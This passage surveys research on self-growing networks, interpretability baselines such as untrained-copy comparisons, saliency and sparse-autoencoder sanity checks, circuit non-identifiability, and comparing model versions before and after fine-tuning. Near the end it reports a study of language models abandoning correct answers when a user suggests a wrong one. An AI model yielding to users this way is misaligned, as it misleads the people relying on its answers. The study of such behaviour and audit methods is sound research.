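All of these methods change the wiring during a training run. The Lifelong Neural Developmental Program, presented in *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), instead changes the wiring of simulated agents while they act, with no separate training run.

Each unit and each connection has a short list of numbers describing its state, which the program updates as the agent acts. The states of connections also depend on the reward the agent has just received. At every step, the program calculates two probabilities:

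P(add a connection from i to j) = f₊(h_i, h_j)

P(remove the connection from i to j) = f₋(e_ij)

Here, h_i and h_j are the states of the two units, and e_ij is the state of the connection. The functions f₊ and f₋ are small neural networks, and the program uses the same two everywhere in the agent's network. Plantec and colleagues evolved both functions over 10,000 generations, together with the rule that changes the weights. They fixed the number of units at 32 or 64 and allowed connections only from inputs to hidden units, between hidden units, and from hidden units to outputs.

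In one task, the agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells, with food at one end. Each time the task restarts, the food has a 50% chance of changing ends. Most evolved agents return to the end where they last found food and try the other end if it isn't there. In one plotted example, the network adds connections towards the output for the better direction and removes connections to the other output.

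Letting networks change their connections raised the average score on the food task but not the best score. It helped most in balancing a pole on a cart, where some agents that started without connections learned to balance it, while agents with fixed wiring failed. In swinging up a two-part pendulum, it made no significant difference for most starting networks and lowered the average score when the network started fully connected. In balancing a single pendulum, only a few runs found a solution, and the failed runs tended to evolve rules that produced empty networks. The version with changing connections also had more evolved parameters (1,854 against 1,468), which may explain some of its advantage.

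The search would be impractical on physical robots because 10,000 generations, with 128 candidates per generation and three trials for each, require almost four million trials. Engineers could evolve a rule in simulation and install it on a robot, but Plantec and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how the method would scale to more complex tasks.

### Making added units useful

A program can add a unit without improving the network, and recent work has looked at when new units help. Jia and Zhou's own method adds a unit where a weight doesn't settle. For each connection, the program keeps the last T weight updates and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It marks the connection as unstable if

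μ − λσ ≤ 0 ≤ μ + λσ and (σ / (|μ| + ε))² > θ

The designers choose λ and θ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose λ is 1. If the updates alternate between +0.02 and −0.02, their mean is 0 and the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02, so the first condition holds. If they alternate between 0.019 and 0.021, the range runs from 0.019 to 0.021 and the condition fails, because the weight is moving steadily in one direction.

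Jia and Zhou treat an unsettled weight as a sign that the network needs more capacity at that point. The program inserts a new unit on a second route beside the existing connection, with very small weights so that the robot's behaviour hardly changes at first. It also adds some connections at random and regularly removes weak ones whose weights have stopped changing.

In tests on three simulated control tasks, the growing network learned to imitate a larger one. Without the removal step, the networks performed about as well but became far larger, with an average final size of 6,128 parameters instead of 84 for balancing the pole, and 16,707 instead of 140 for landing the spacecraft. On the landing task, a fixed network with about twice as many parameters as the grown one did slightly better late in training. The method's main advantage was that nobody had to choose the network's size in advance.

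Lillo and Cheney found that units added to an image-recognition network soon had activations about as strong as those of older units but received much weaker gradients. Training therefore changed the new units less, so they may take time to become useful. The problem got worse when the program added units more often within the same training time, which left new units little time to develop a useful effect on the output before the next change. CLARE probably avoids some of this difficulty because only the new adapters change during training.

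Growing a network can still improve training without producing better wiring. Lillo and Cheney's growing network reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for one that started large and lost units. When they retrained the two final layouts from scratch, they found no significant difference, so the advantage came from the process of growing.

Kong and Sutton tested growing networks on a long series of image tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a new way. Networks with fixed wiring gradually became worse at learning new tasks. A network that froze the incoming weights of older units also became worse, because it had to keep using features that no longer suited the task. Adding units while leaving all the weights trainable prevented this decline. But Kong and Sutton measured accuracy only on the task being learned, so their results don't show whether these networks remembered earlier tasks.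 CLARE can freeze its old adapters without having to keep using them, because its software switches on only one adapter at each layer.

### Does growth go "beyond programming"?

The only physical robot in these studies is Römer and colleagues' laboratory arm. None of the studies tested a robot that changes its network's connections in commercial service. The results are still relevant to the more general question of whether a network that grows by a designed rule has gone beyond its programming.

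People can write a rule for how a network adds and removes its own connections without being able to predict, before running it, what structure it will produce. Kazanskii started networks with 20, 40, 80 and 160 units and trained them to recognise pictures of clothing. He set no target size, but they ended at similar sizes, averaging 62, 53, 55 and 51 units. The number of connections between hidden units still differed, averaging 1,449 in the networks that started with 20 units and 631 in those that started with 160.

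The designers still controlled much of the outcome. When Kong and Sutton let a program remove units that seemed dead, the network settled at a nearly constant size. On scrambled digits, however, doubling the number of units added per task roughly doubled that size. Kazanskii's results also depended less on the network's internal signals than the rule suggests. Among the units that qualified for splitting, choosing those whose activations changed least gave almost the same size and accuracy as choosing those whose activations changed most. Two measurements determined which units to remove, and shuffling either one among the units also made little difference. The final size seems to have depended mainly on the overall balance between adding and removing units.

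Networks that don't grow also have unforeseen structure, since nobody foresees the weights that ordinary training sets. If "programmed" means that people foresaw the result, much of any trained network goes beyond its programming. CLARE's growth is programmed in the sense that people specified the process. The Lifelong Neural Developmental Program is less clear in that sense, because people specified the search that found the rule but not the rule itself.

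Engineers can establish limits on what a rule can change before a robot starts learning, even if they can't predict the wiring it will end up with. In all of these methods, the designers fix the network's inputs and outputs, so growth can't give a robot a new sensor or motor. CLARE can add adapters only of a set form and only in chosen layers. Neuroplastic Expansion can't grow a network beyond its preset size.

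Added structure can also be easier to trace than a change in existing weights. If a developer saves CLARE's error measurements and threshold, an engineer can use them to work out why a layer gained an adapter. In the invented case, the two scores of 3 fully explain why the adapter was added, but they don't explain what its 16,384 weights do, because training on the demonstrations, not the rule, set those weights.

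## Testing whether a structure came from training or from the design

A developer who keeps CLARE's records can work out why an adapter exists, but most structures inside a robot's network have no such record. An engineer who finds a unit that responds to cups, or activations that reveal the gripper's position, sees only the finished network and may assume that training produced what they found.

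The two-input network shows how this can go wrong. At its starting weights of 0.1, each hidden unit has the value 0.2 when a cup is in view and someone has asked for it, 0.1 when only one of these is true, and 0 when neither is. A probe that answers "yes" above 0.15 therefore detects a requested cup without error before any training. Training then removes this information by bringing the instruction's weights to 0. The hidden units now respond only to the camera, so no probe can tell a requested cup from one nobody asked for.

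### The baseline procedure

The engineer should start by listing everything people specified before training: the wiring, the sensors, the loss, the training data, the starting weights and any target signals. For GR00T N1.7, the list would include the rule that the action module reads the language model's word-related output only at every fourth layer. The engineer should also decide in advance how to do the analysis, such as how strongly a unit must respond to cups to count as a cup detector.

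The next step is to run the same analysis on four kinds of comparison network. An untrained copy has the same wiring but random weights, so nothing in it can come from training. Copies trained from other random starting weights show how much depends on chance. The last two kinds change only the training data or only the wiring, to test the influence of each.

| Result | What it suggests | What remains unclear |
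|---|---|---|
| The structure is as strong in untrained copies as in the trained network | The wiring, the inputs or the analysis produces it | Which of the three, and whether the trained network uses it |
| It is missing from untrained copies and appears after training from every random start | Training produces it reliably | Whether the data or the wiring steers training towards it |
| It appears after training from some random starts only | Training produced it, partly by chance | Whether the other copies lack it or the analysis missed it |
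| It disappears when the same wiring learns from other data | It depends on the data | Which difference between the datasets matters |
| It appears with various datasets but not in other wiring | The wiring steers training towards it | Whether the other wiring learned the task as well, and whether the analysis suits it |
| It appears in various kinds of wiring trained on the same data | The data or the objective favours it | Whether the designs share an overlooked choice, such as the same targets |

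Comparing the trained network with several untrained copies is more reliable than comparing it with one, because some random weights happen to score higher than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking whether the trained network scores higher than all of B untrained copies. If training had no effect on the score, the probability of this would be 1/(B + 1). With 20 copies, that is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper also suggests less drastic comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers to see whether the structure depends on it, or using a partly trained version.

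Comparing the trained network with untrained copies takes little compute, since the engineer only has to generate random weights and run the network. The other comparisons require new training runs, which for a large VLA may be too expensive for anyone but its developer.

### A probe that scores 92%

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell from a policy's activations whether an object is to the left or right of the gripper. The two positions are equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe is right 92% of the time, and the researcher is inclined to say that the policy has learned where objects are.

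A new probe of the same kind scores 71% on an untrained copy of the policy. Random weights mix the camera's numbers but don't erase them, so the probe, which is trained on labelled examples, finds some combination that varies with the object's position. Half of the 42 points therefore needed no training of the policy, and only the other 21, between 71% and 92%, are evidence that the policy learned something.

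Even this 21-point gap can have more than one explanation, so the researcher should also train a probe on the raw inputs. If that probe scores 90%, the object's position was already almost as easy to read from the camera image as from the trained network. The random layers lost some of that information and the trained layers kept it, so the policy learned in training to preserve the position rather than work it out. If the probe scores only 55%, there is a better case that the trained layers made the position easier to read, although the random layers alone account for the rise from 55% to 71%.

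The researcher should also check how much the scores vary between untrained copies. If 20 copies score between 64% and 77%, the trained network's lead ranges from 15 to 28 points.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple probe trained on activations from a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. The probe could classify film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests.

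The paper calls comparison with a random network "a low bar". A structure that passes this test is related to training, but the network may not use it. In Grant and colleagues' study, for example, probes could identify the kind of instruction almost perfectly, even in policies whose behavior often did not reflect it.

### Explanations that survive randomisation

An explanation map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. One simple version uses the gradient of the output S with respect to each pixel of the image x:

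E(x) = ∂S/∂x

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of saliency map on image-recognition networks. In one test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess on new images, so if the maps explained real recognition, they should have looked very different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

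Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, randomising many layers left the outline of a bird visible but changed the pattern of positive and negative values.

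Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a one-layer network that scans the whole image with the same small filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

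A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome depends on the images. When images contained more than one object but only one determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. This is plausible, because if an image contains only one object, a good explanation and an edge detector will both highlight it. The untrained copy is still as useful as before, but a fair test needs inputs on which learned and unlearned structure would look different.

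### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features. It compares trained language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to several kinds of random copy. Some copies have the weights from just before training began. Others have new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, because the size of the weights also affects activations.

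One study fitted autoencoders to trained and random versions of several models and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used the explanation to judge which words activated it. The accuracy scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model tested. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

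The features did differ. Many of those in the random copies responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers", because even a random network receives similar numbers each time the same word appears. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores don't show whether a feature required learning, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones. With camera images and joint readings, autoencoders might or might not find such a difference.

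Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They studied trained language models with three kinds of limited autoencoder. One fixed the features' directions at random values, another fixed the patterns that activated the features at random values, and the third kept the directions close to random ones. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing features could change specific facts in the model's output, they scored 0.73, against 0.72.

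The second comparison matters for robots because researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that a feature is real. If changing a feature makes the robot choose another object, then the feature's direction affects behaviour. But features with partly random settings can do about as well, so this result doesn't show that training organised the network around that direction.

### Behaviour from wiring alone

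In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) showed in simulation that wiring can also produce useful behaviour without trained weights. Their program evolved the wiring much as NEAT does, and could also change a unit's activation function, but it didn't adjust individual weights. It gave every connection in a network the same weight and tried six values from −2 to 2. Networks that did well across these values, especially those with few connections, were the most likely to be chosen as parents of the next generation.

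Gaier and Ha then compared the resulting networks with standard hand-designed ones on three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and driving a car. The table shows the average reward over 100 trials, where higher is better:

| Task and wiring | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, found by search | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
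| Pole, hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking, found by search | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving, found by search | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving, hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

When all connections shared one random weight, the wiring found by search scored 515 on the pole task and the hand-designed wiring scored 7. With trained weights, both did well. The wiring found by search therefore contained most of a solution and the hand-designed wiring almost none, which would be hard to tell from the trained networks' scores.

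The program chose the wiring over many generations by its reward on the task, so the learning went into the connections instead of the weights. In the driving task, the inputs also came from a separate network that had already learned to compress the camera image. These results therefore don't show that the networks could act without learning. An engineer who describes such wiring as "designed" should add that a search designed it using the task itself.

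The usual untrained copy, in which each connection has its own random weight, can hide what the wiring contributes. With separate random weights, the pole score fell from 515 to 57. Gaier and Ha explain that the networks depend on consistent weights, especially consistent signs. An engineer who tested only such copies would conclude that the behaviour came from trained weights, and miss how much of it came from the wiring. A structure's absence from untrained copies is therefore weaker evidence that it came from training than its presence is that it came from the design.

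*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) achieved good performance with separate random weights, which Gaier and Ha had failed to do. Its algorithm fixes the weights of a standard image-recognition network at random values, learns a score for each connection, and uses only the connections with the highest scores. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) instead keeps the random connections fixed and evolves the units. In all of these cases, the weights are untrained, but another part of the network has adapted to the task.

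### Grid cells in navigation networks

Grid cells are neurons in the brains of rats and other mammals that become active when the animal is at certain places, which form a hexagonal grid across the floor. In 2018, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported that units with similar activity patterns emerged in a recurrent network trained to track its position from its own movements. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) made a similar claim. Nobody had programmed a grid into the networks, so the structure seemed clearly to have come from learning. The finding also suggested that evolution and gradient descent had produced the same solution to navigation.

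However, the engineers had chosen how to represent the correct answers. The targets for Banino and colleagues' network included the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is active around one location. In *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete varied the architecture and training settings of such models. They found that networks could learn to track their position without developing grids, and argued that the grids depended more on particular choices by the researchers, above all the form of these targets, than on the task of navigation.

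Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that grids appear reliably under the conditions their earlier theory predicts, and not otherwise. On this view, Schaeffer and colleagues' negative results confirmed the theory.

The theory helps explain why the targets matter so much. In outline, it treats the pattern that a unit learns as a sum of waves across the floor, and training favours the waves that are strongest in the targets. Suppose each target is a simple bump of width σ around one location. The strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is then

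exp(−σ²k²/2)

which is greatest at k = 0, so no particular spacing stands out. Now suppose that the engineers subtract a wider bump, so that each target has a positive centre and a negative surround. With widths σ₁ and σ₂ and equal totals, the strength becomes

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is 0 at k = 0 and greatest at

k² = 2·ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

If the widths are 10 cm and 20 cm, k is about 0.096 per centimetre, which gives a wavelength (2π/k) of about 65 cm. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength to about 131 cm. Three such waves 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal grid, and the theory predicts that this arrangement will emerge if the units can't have negative activations. In this simplified case, the engineers don't specify a grid, but their choice of target determines whether there is a preferred spacing and what it is.

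The two sides agree more about the experiments than the titles suggest. Both accept that grids appear with some training targets and not with others. They disagree about whether the targets that work are a reasonable model of the brain or a choice that builds in the result. The grid is both learned and designed, because training set the weights that produce it, and people chose the targets that made training produce a grid.

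Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reproduced grid-like units in navigation networks that used vision, "under a proper setting of training parameters". They also found such units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, and took this as a sign that grid coding is generally effective. But if grids appear without navigation, finding one in a navigation network is poor evidence that navigation produced it. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtained grids with an additional rule about how the network's activity should change as it moves, which is another human choice to account for.

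### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

The baseline procedure assumes that the researcher can specify which structure to look for. A circuit is a set of units and connections that produces some behaviour, and often more than one circuit could produce the same behaviour. After training, each hidden unit in the two-input network adds about 0.5 to the output when a cup is in view. If the robot reaches whenever the output is above 0.4, either unit alone explains the reaching, and so do both together. Observing the robot reach for cups can't settle which explanation is right, a problem researchers call non-identifiability.

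Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the problem in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations such as AND and OR.

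They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that behaved like the algorithms' steps. A match counted only if changing the activations also changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Activation experiments therefore narrow the possibilities but may still leave many.

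As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to do several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Robots' networks are much larger, which suggests more interpretations, but they also do many things, which suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that this is still far from a large transformer, where nobody can list all the circuits.

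A search may return only one of several circuits behind a behavior. An engineer who wants to stop a robot from reaching for cups may be satisfied with any circuit that allows it, but the limitation matters more when researchers ask where a circuit came from. If a search finds different circuits in two copies of a network trained from different random starts, both copies may contain both circuits, so the result doesn't show that chance decided which circuit formed. Researchers can reduce the risk of misreading such a result by first repeating the search on the same network, and by comparing properties that all the circuits share, such as whether they depend on the instruction.

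### Measuring the errors of an audit method

Researchers can find out how often a method goes wrong by testing it on a network whose internal workings they already know. For example, an engineer can set the weights of the two-input network by hand so that the output is

ReLU(c) − ReLU(c − i)

The first unit responds to the cup, and the second cancels that response unless someone has asked for the cup. A good audit method should find both roles. A method that finds only the first misses the pathway that makes the robot follow instructions.

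An engineer can measure a method's errors by testing it on many networks whose pathways are already known. If the networks contain 100 pathways and the method reports 60, of which 45 are real, it has missed 55% of the pathways, and a quarter of its reports are false. The engineer then knows roughly how much to trust the method on a real robot, provided the robot's network resembles the test networks.

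Korznikov and colleagues ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders, using artificial activations instead of a complete network. They created 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and generated each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder on the activations and counted a feature as found if one of the autoencoder's directions closely matched it.

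When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder found almost none of them. One found 3 out of 3,200, although it reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

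Swann and colleagues' autoencoders for π0.5 also use a TopK rule, which did best in this test, but they differ in size and data, so the 43% doesn't apply to them. The bias towards common features is more worrying for a safety audit. A robot's response to a person falling in front of it may matter more than how it grasps a cup, but will appear far less often in the data. Failing to find a feature for that response with an autoencoder therefore doesn't show that the pathway is missing.

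### Applying the baselines to robot policies

Several robot experiments described earlier include parts of the baseline procedure. Figure's comparison of random and pretrained starting weights isolates the effect of the starting weights on performance, but doesn't identify the structures responsible. Swann and colleagues compared two versions of π0.5 trained on different data, but both came from the same pretrained model, so features the versions share could come from that earlier training, from the wiring or from the analysis.

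For a VLA, the engineer also has to decide what "untrained" means. A copy with all its weights randomized shows what the wiring and inputs can produce alone. A copy with the original vision-language weights and a new, random action module shows what was there before the robot training. These comparisons could test the earlier explanation of how units related to the word "slow" came to affect the arm's speed in Häon and colleagues' study. The fully random copy would probably have no such units, and the original vision-language model should have them, but without their effect on movement.

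Grant and colleagues injected random activations into a policy that was already trained. This doesn't replace a comparison with an untrained copy, because it doesn't show which parts of the policy's response required training.

The four-layer pattern in GR00T N1.7 would be a good place to try the full procedure, because it already has a specific explanation. If the spacing comes from the wiring, some form of the pattern should appear in untrained copies when the instruction changes. The pattern should also repeat every three layers in a version whose action module reads the language output at every third layer, whatever its training data.

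## Finding what an update changed inside the network

Comparing a robot's policy with an untrained copy can show that a structure required training, but not which round of training produced it, and a policy may have been through many. To find out what one update changed, an engineer compares the versions from before and after it, a method called version comparison or model diffing. This may be easier than explaining a whole network, since an update usually involves far less training than the network has already had. Most evidence on what these comparisons find comes from language models, not robots.

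### The order of the comparison

The engineer should confirm which weight files the robot ran before and after the update, then list every difference in wiring, weights and surrounding code. If the code changed too, running each set of weights with each version of the code will show which change matters.

Next, both versions should process identical recorded inputs, including the same images, instruction, joint readings and any random numbers the policy uses. Live trials are less useful at this stage because once two robots move differently, their cameras record different scenes, and it becomes hard to tell which later differences come from the network.

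The engineer can then compare activations. Simple subtraction can mislead here, because a difference at layer 10 may have started at layer 2. *TuCo* (2025) isolates what fine-tuning contributes at each layer ℓ:

contribution of layer ℓ = f_new(x, ℓ) − f_old(x, ℓ)

Here x denotes the activations entering the layer in the new version of the network. Both versions of the layer receive the same x, so any difference between their outputs comes from the layer's weights.

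The last step is to patch activations from one version into the other. The cup network that lost part of its old skill illustrates this. Fine-tuning lowered the first hidden unit's outgoing weight, v1, from 1 to about 0.71. With a cup in view and the instruction off, it also lowered that unit's activation from 1 to 0.5 and the output from 1 to 0.35.

Copying the new activation of 0.5 into the old network lowers its output to 0.5, which is 77% of the full change. Copying the old activation of 1 into the new network raises its output only to 0.71, which reverses 55% of the change. The percentages differ because the update changed the weights on both sides of the hidden unit, and those weights multiply each other. Patching in both directions is therefore worthwhile.

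### Why counting changed weights misleads

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 weights. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes it with a LoRA adapter of rank 8:

W' = W + BA

B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as the layer's million weights. Each of the million entries in BA is a sum of eight products, so merging BA into W can change every weight in the layer. An engineer could therefore accurately describe the same update as adjusting 1.6% as many numbers as the layer contains or as changing 100% of its weights.

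An update can also be measured by its rank, the number of independent combinations of a layer's inputs that it responds to. A rank-8 adapter responds to only eight combinations of the layer's 1,000 inputs, and the layer's output is unchanged for any input that contains none of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning (RL) changed only 5–30% of the weights in ten language models, but that the changes to almost every table of weights were nearly full-rank. An RL update can therefore change fewer weights than the adapter does and still have a higher rank.

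The number of weights counted as changed also depends on how small a change is ignored. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) treats weights as unchanged if they stay within a set tolerance of their original values. By that measure, 70–95% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with about 5–15% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A wider tolerance would raise both figures.

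None of these numbers measures an update's effect on behaviour. In the cup network, if v2 is 0, a2 can rise from 0 to 100 without affecting the output. But if a1 and v1 are 1, changing b1 from 0 to −1 means the robot no longer reaches when the instruction is on.

### Features that only look new

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two versions of a network at once. It learns one set of features for both, but gives each feature a separate direction in each version:

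old activations ≈ Σ f_j · d_j^old, new activations ≈ Σ f_j · d_j^new

(Each sum also includes a constant, omitted here.) The activation f_j of feature j is the same in both sums. If the feature helps to rebuild only the new version's activations, d_j^old should shrink to zero. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions with the score

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d^new‖ − ‖d^old‖) / max(‖d^new‖, ‖d^old‖))

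A feature whose old and new directions have equal lengths scores 0.5, and one whose old direction is zero scores 1. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a score of 1 often does not mean that fine-tuning created the feature, because the usual training formula can produce such scores for features that both versions have.

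The formula includes an L1 penalty, f_j · (‖d_j^old‖ + ‖d_j^new‖), which keeps the number of active features low. Suppose f is 1 and a concept has strength 1 in the new version and 0.3 in the old one. If training minimises (strength − d)² + 0.8·d for each version, the best length d is the strength minus 0.4, or 0 if that is negative. The length is then 0.6 for the new version and 0 for the old one, so the feature scores 1 even though the old version had the concept at 30% of the new strength.

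The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each version adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each version, also add 2, so the penalty doesn't push training towards the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with one feature labelled old and the other new, although both pointed in the same direction.

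Latent Scaling finds the multiplier β that best fits the supposedly new feature to the old version's activations, does the same for the new version, and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 supports the label "new", and a ratio near 1 means that the feature is equally present in both versions. In the invented case, the ratio is 0.3. Further ratios show whether the crosscoder missed the concept in the old version or rebuilt it from other features.

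A rule called BatchTopK also replaced the L1 penalty. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of examples, so splitting a concept into two features takes up two of that number instead of one. Nothing directly penalises a direction's length.

Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder by comparing the original Gemma 2 2B language model with the version trained for chat. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat version, but most of them failed the check. Most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, including features for refusing harmful requests and for detecting that a user had said something false.

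The researchers tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the original model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features in half by score. At the start of a response, adding the higher-scoring half reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50%, and adding the lower-scoring half reduced it by 6%. Over full responses, all the crosscoder's features together reduced the difference by only 59%, so an engineer who looked only at the features would miss much of what the update did.

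Even if a feature passes the check, fine-tuning may not have created it. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now responds in different situations.

### Reading an update from unrelated inputs

Minder also led *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which uses a simpler comparison. The researchers ran language models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning the models on a narrow subject. For each of the first five positions, they averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations across the samples. They then translated this average into words and added it to the model's activations while it wrote.

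The results often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes began to include recipes in unrelated answers. The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that could see these results and give each model up to five prompts identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

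The paper attributes the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant push toward cakes reduces the error on all of them. Removing that push made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better on unrelated text. Adding unrelated examples to the training weakened the traces. When half the examples were unrelated, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, although some models learned the intended false facts less well.

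Broad training for chat left few or no traces. A robot fine-tuned only on loading dishwashers might therefore carry a readable trace of that training in its response to any scene, while a fleet update that mixes several tasks with older data would probably leave a weaker one. An update could also change the network a lot without leaving a trace.

### Does fine-tuning create mechanisms or reuse them?

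*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models keep track of objects. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then has to name the object in one of them. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

The researchers looked for the attention heads involved, which are the parts of a transformer layer that carry information from one position in the input to another. They found a circuit of 72 heads that alone matched the original model's accuracy. In the arithmetic versions, the same 72 heads reached 72–73% accuracy, almost nine-tenths of what the full models achieved. New searches in these versions found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same kinds of work.

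Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism. That fits the evidence, but the circuit also more than doubled in size. Fine-tuning added no attention heads to the models, so the circuit grew by including heads that were already there. In the terms used earlier, this could mean new pathways without new connections.

In the original model, replacing the output of the heads that fetch the object's name with activations copied from the fine-tuned models was enough to match the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This shows that the improvement reaches the answer through those heads, but it may begin in earlier layers, which also affect the heads' output.

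Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in small models whose abilities they controlled, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. One model had learned mainly to count the letter "a" in a string. They fine-tuned it to count "b" in strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. Fine-tuning appeared to erase the original skill, but when the fine-tuning had been gentle, removing 5 to 15 units restored it. They call such a small change on top of an old ability a "wrapper".

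They found something similar in models that write children's stories. One had learned to write plot twists and then been trained not to. A second model had never seen any. At first, both produced twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first did so in 56% of stories and the second in 31%. This matters for safety, since an update that stops a robot from doing something may leave the ability in place for later training to bring back. (As described earlier, the robot model π0 also relearned seemingly forgotten tasks quickly.)

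Jain and colleagues mostly used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in the original training, and the higher rate changed the abilities the model already had more than the lower one did. Their conclusion applies best to fine-tuning at a low learning rate when the model already has a relevant skill.

More recent evidence supports reuse in full-size training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied language models that abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. In three of the five models, restoring eight attention heads to the activations they had without the suggestion reversed 69–92% of the changed answers. Doing the same to eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

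These heads already had this function in the original models, before any training as assistants. Restoring the original weights for some of the heads' calculations in an assistant model barely changed how often it adopted suggested answers. But fine-tuning an original model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a suggested answer, made it adopt suggested answers during chats. The training had connected an existing mechanism to a new kind of input.

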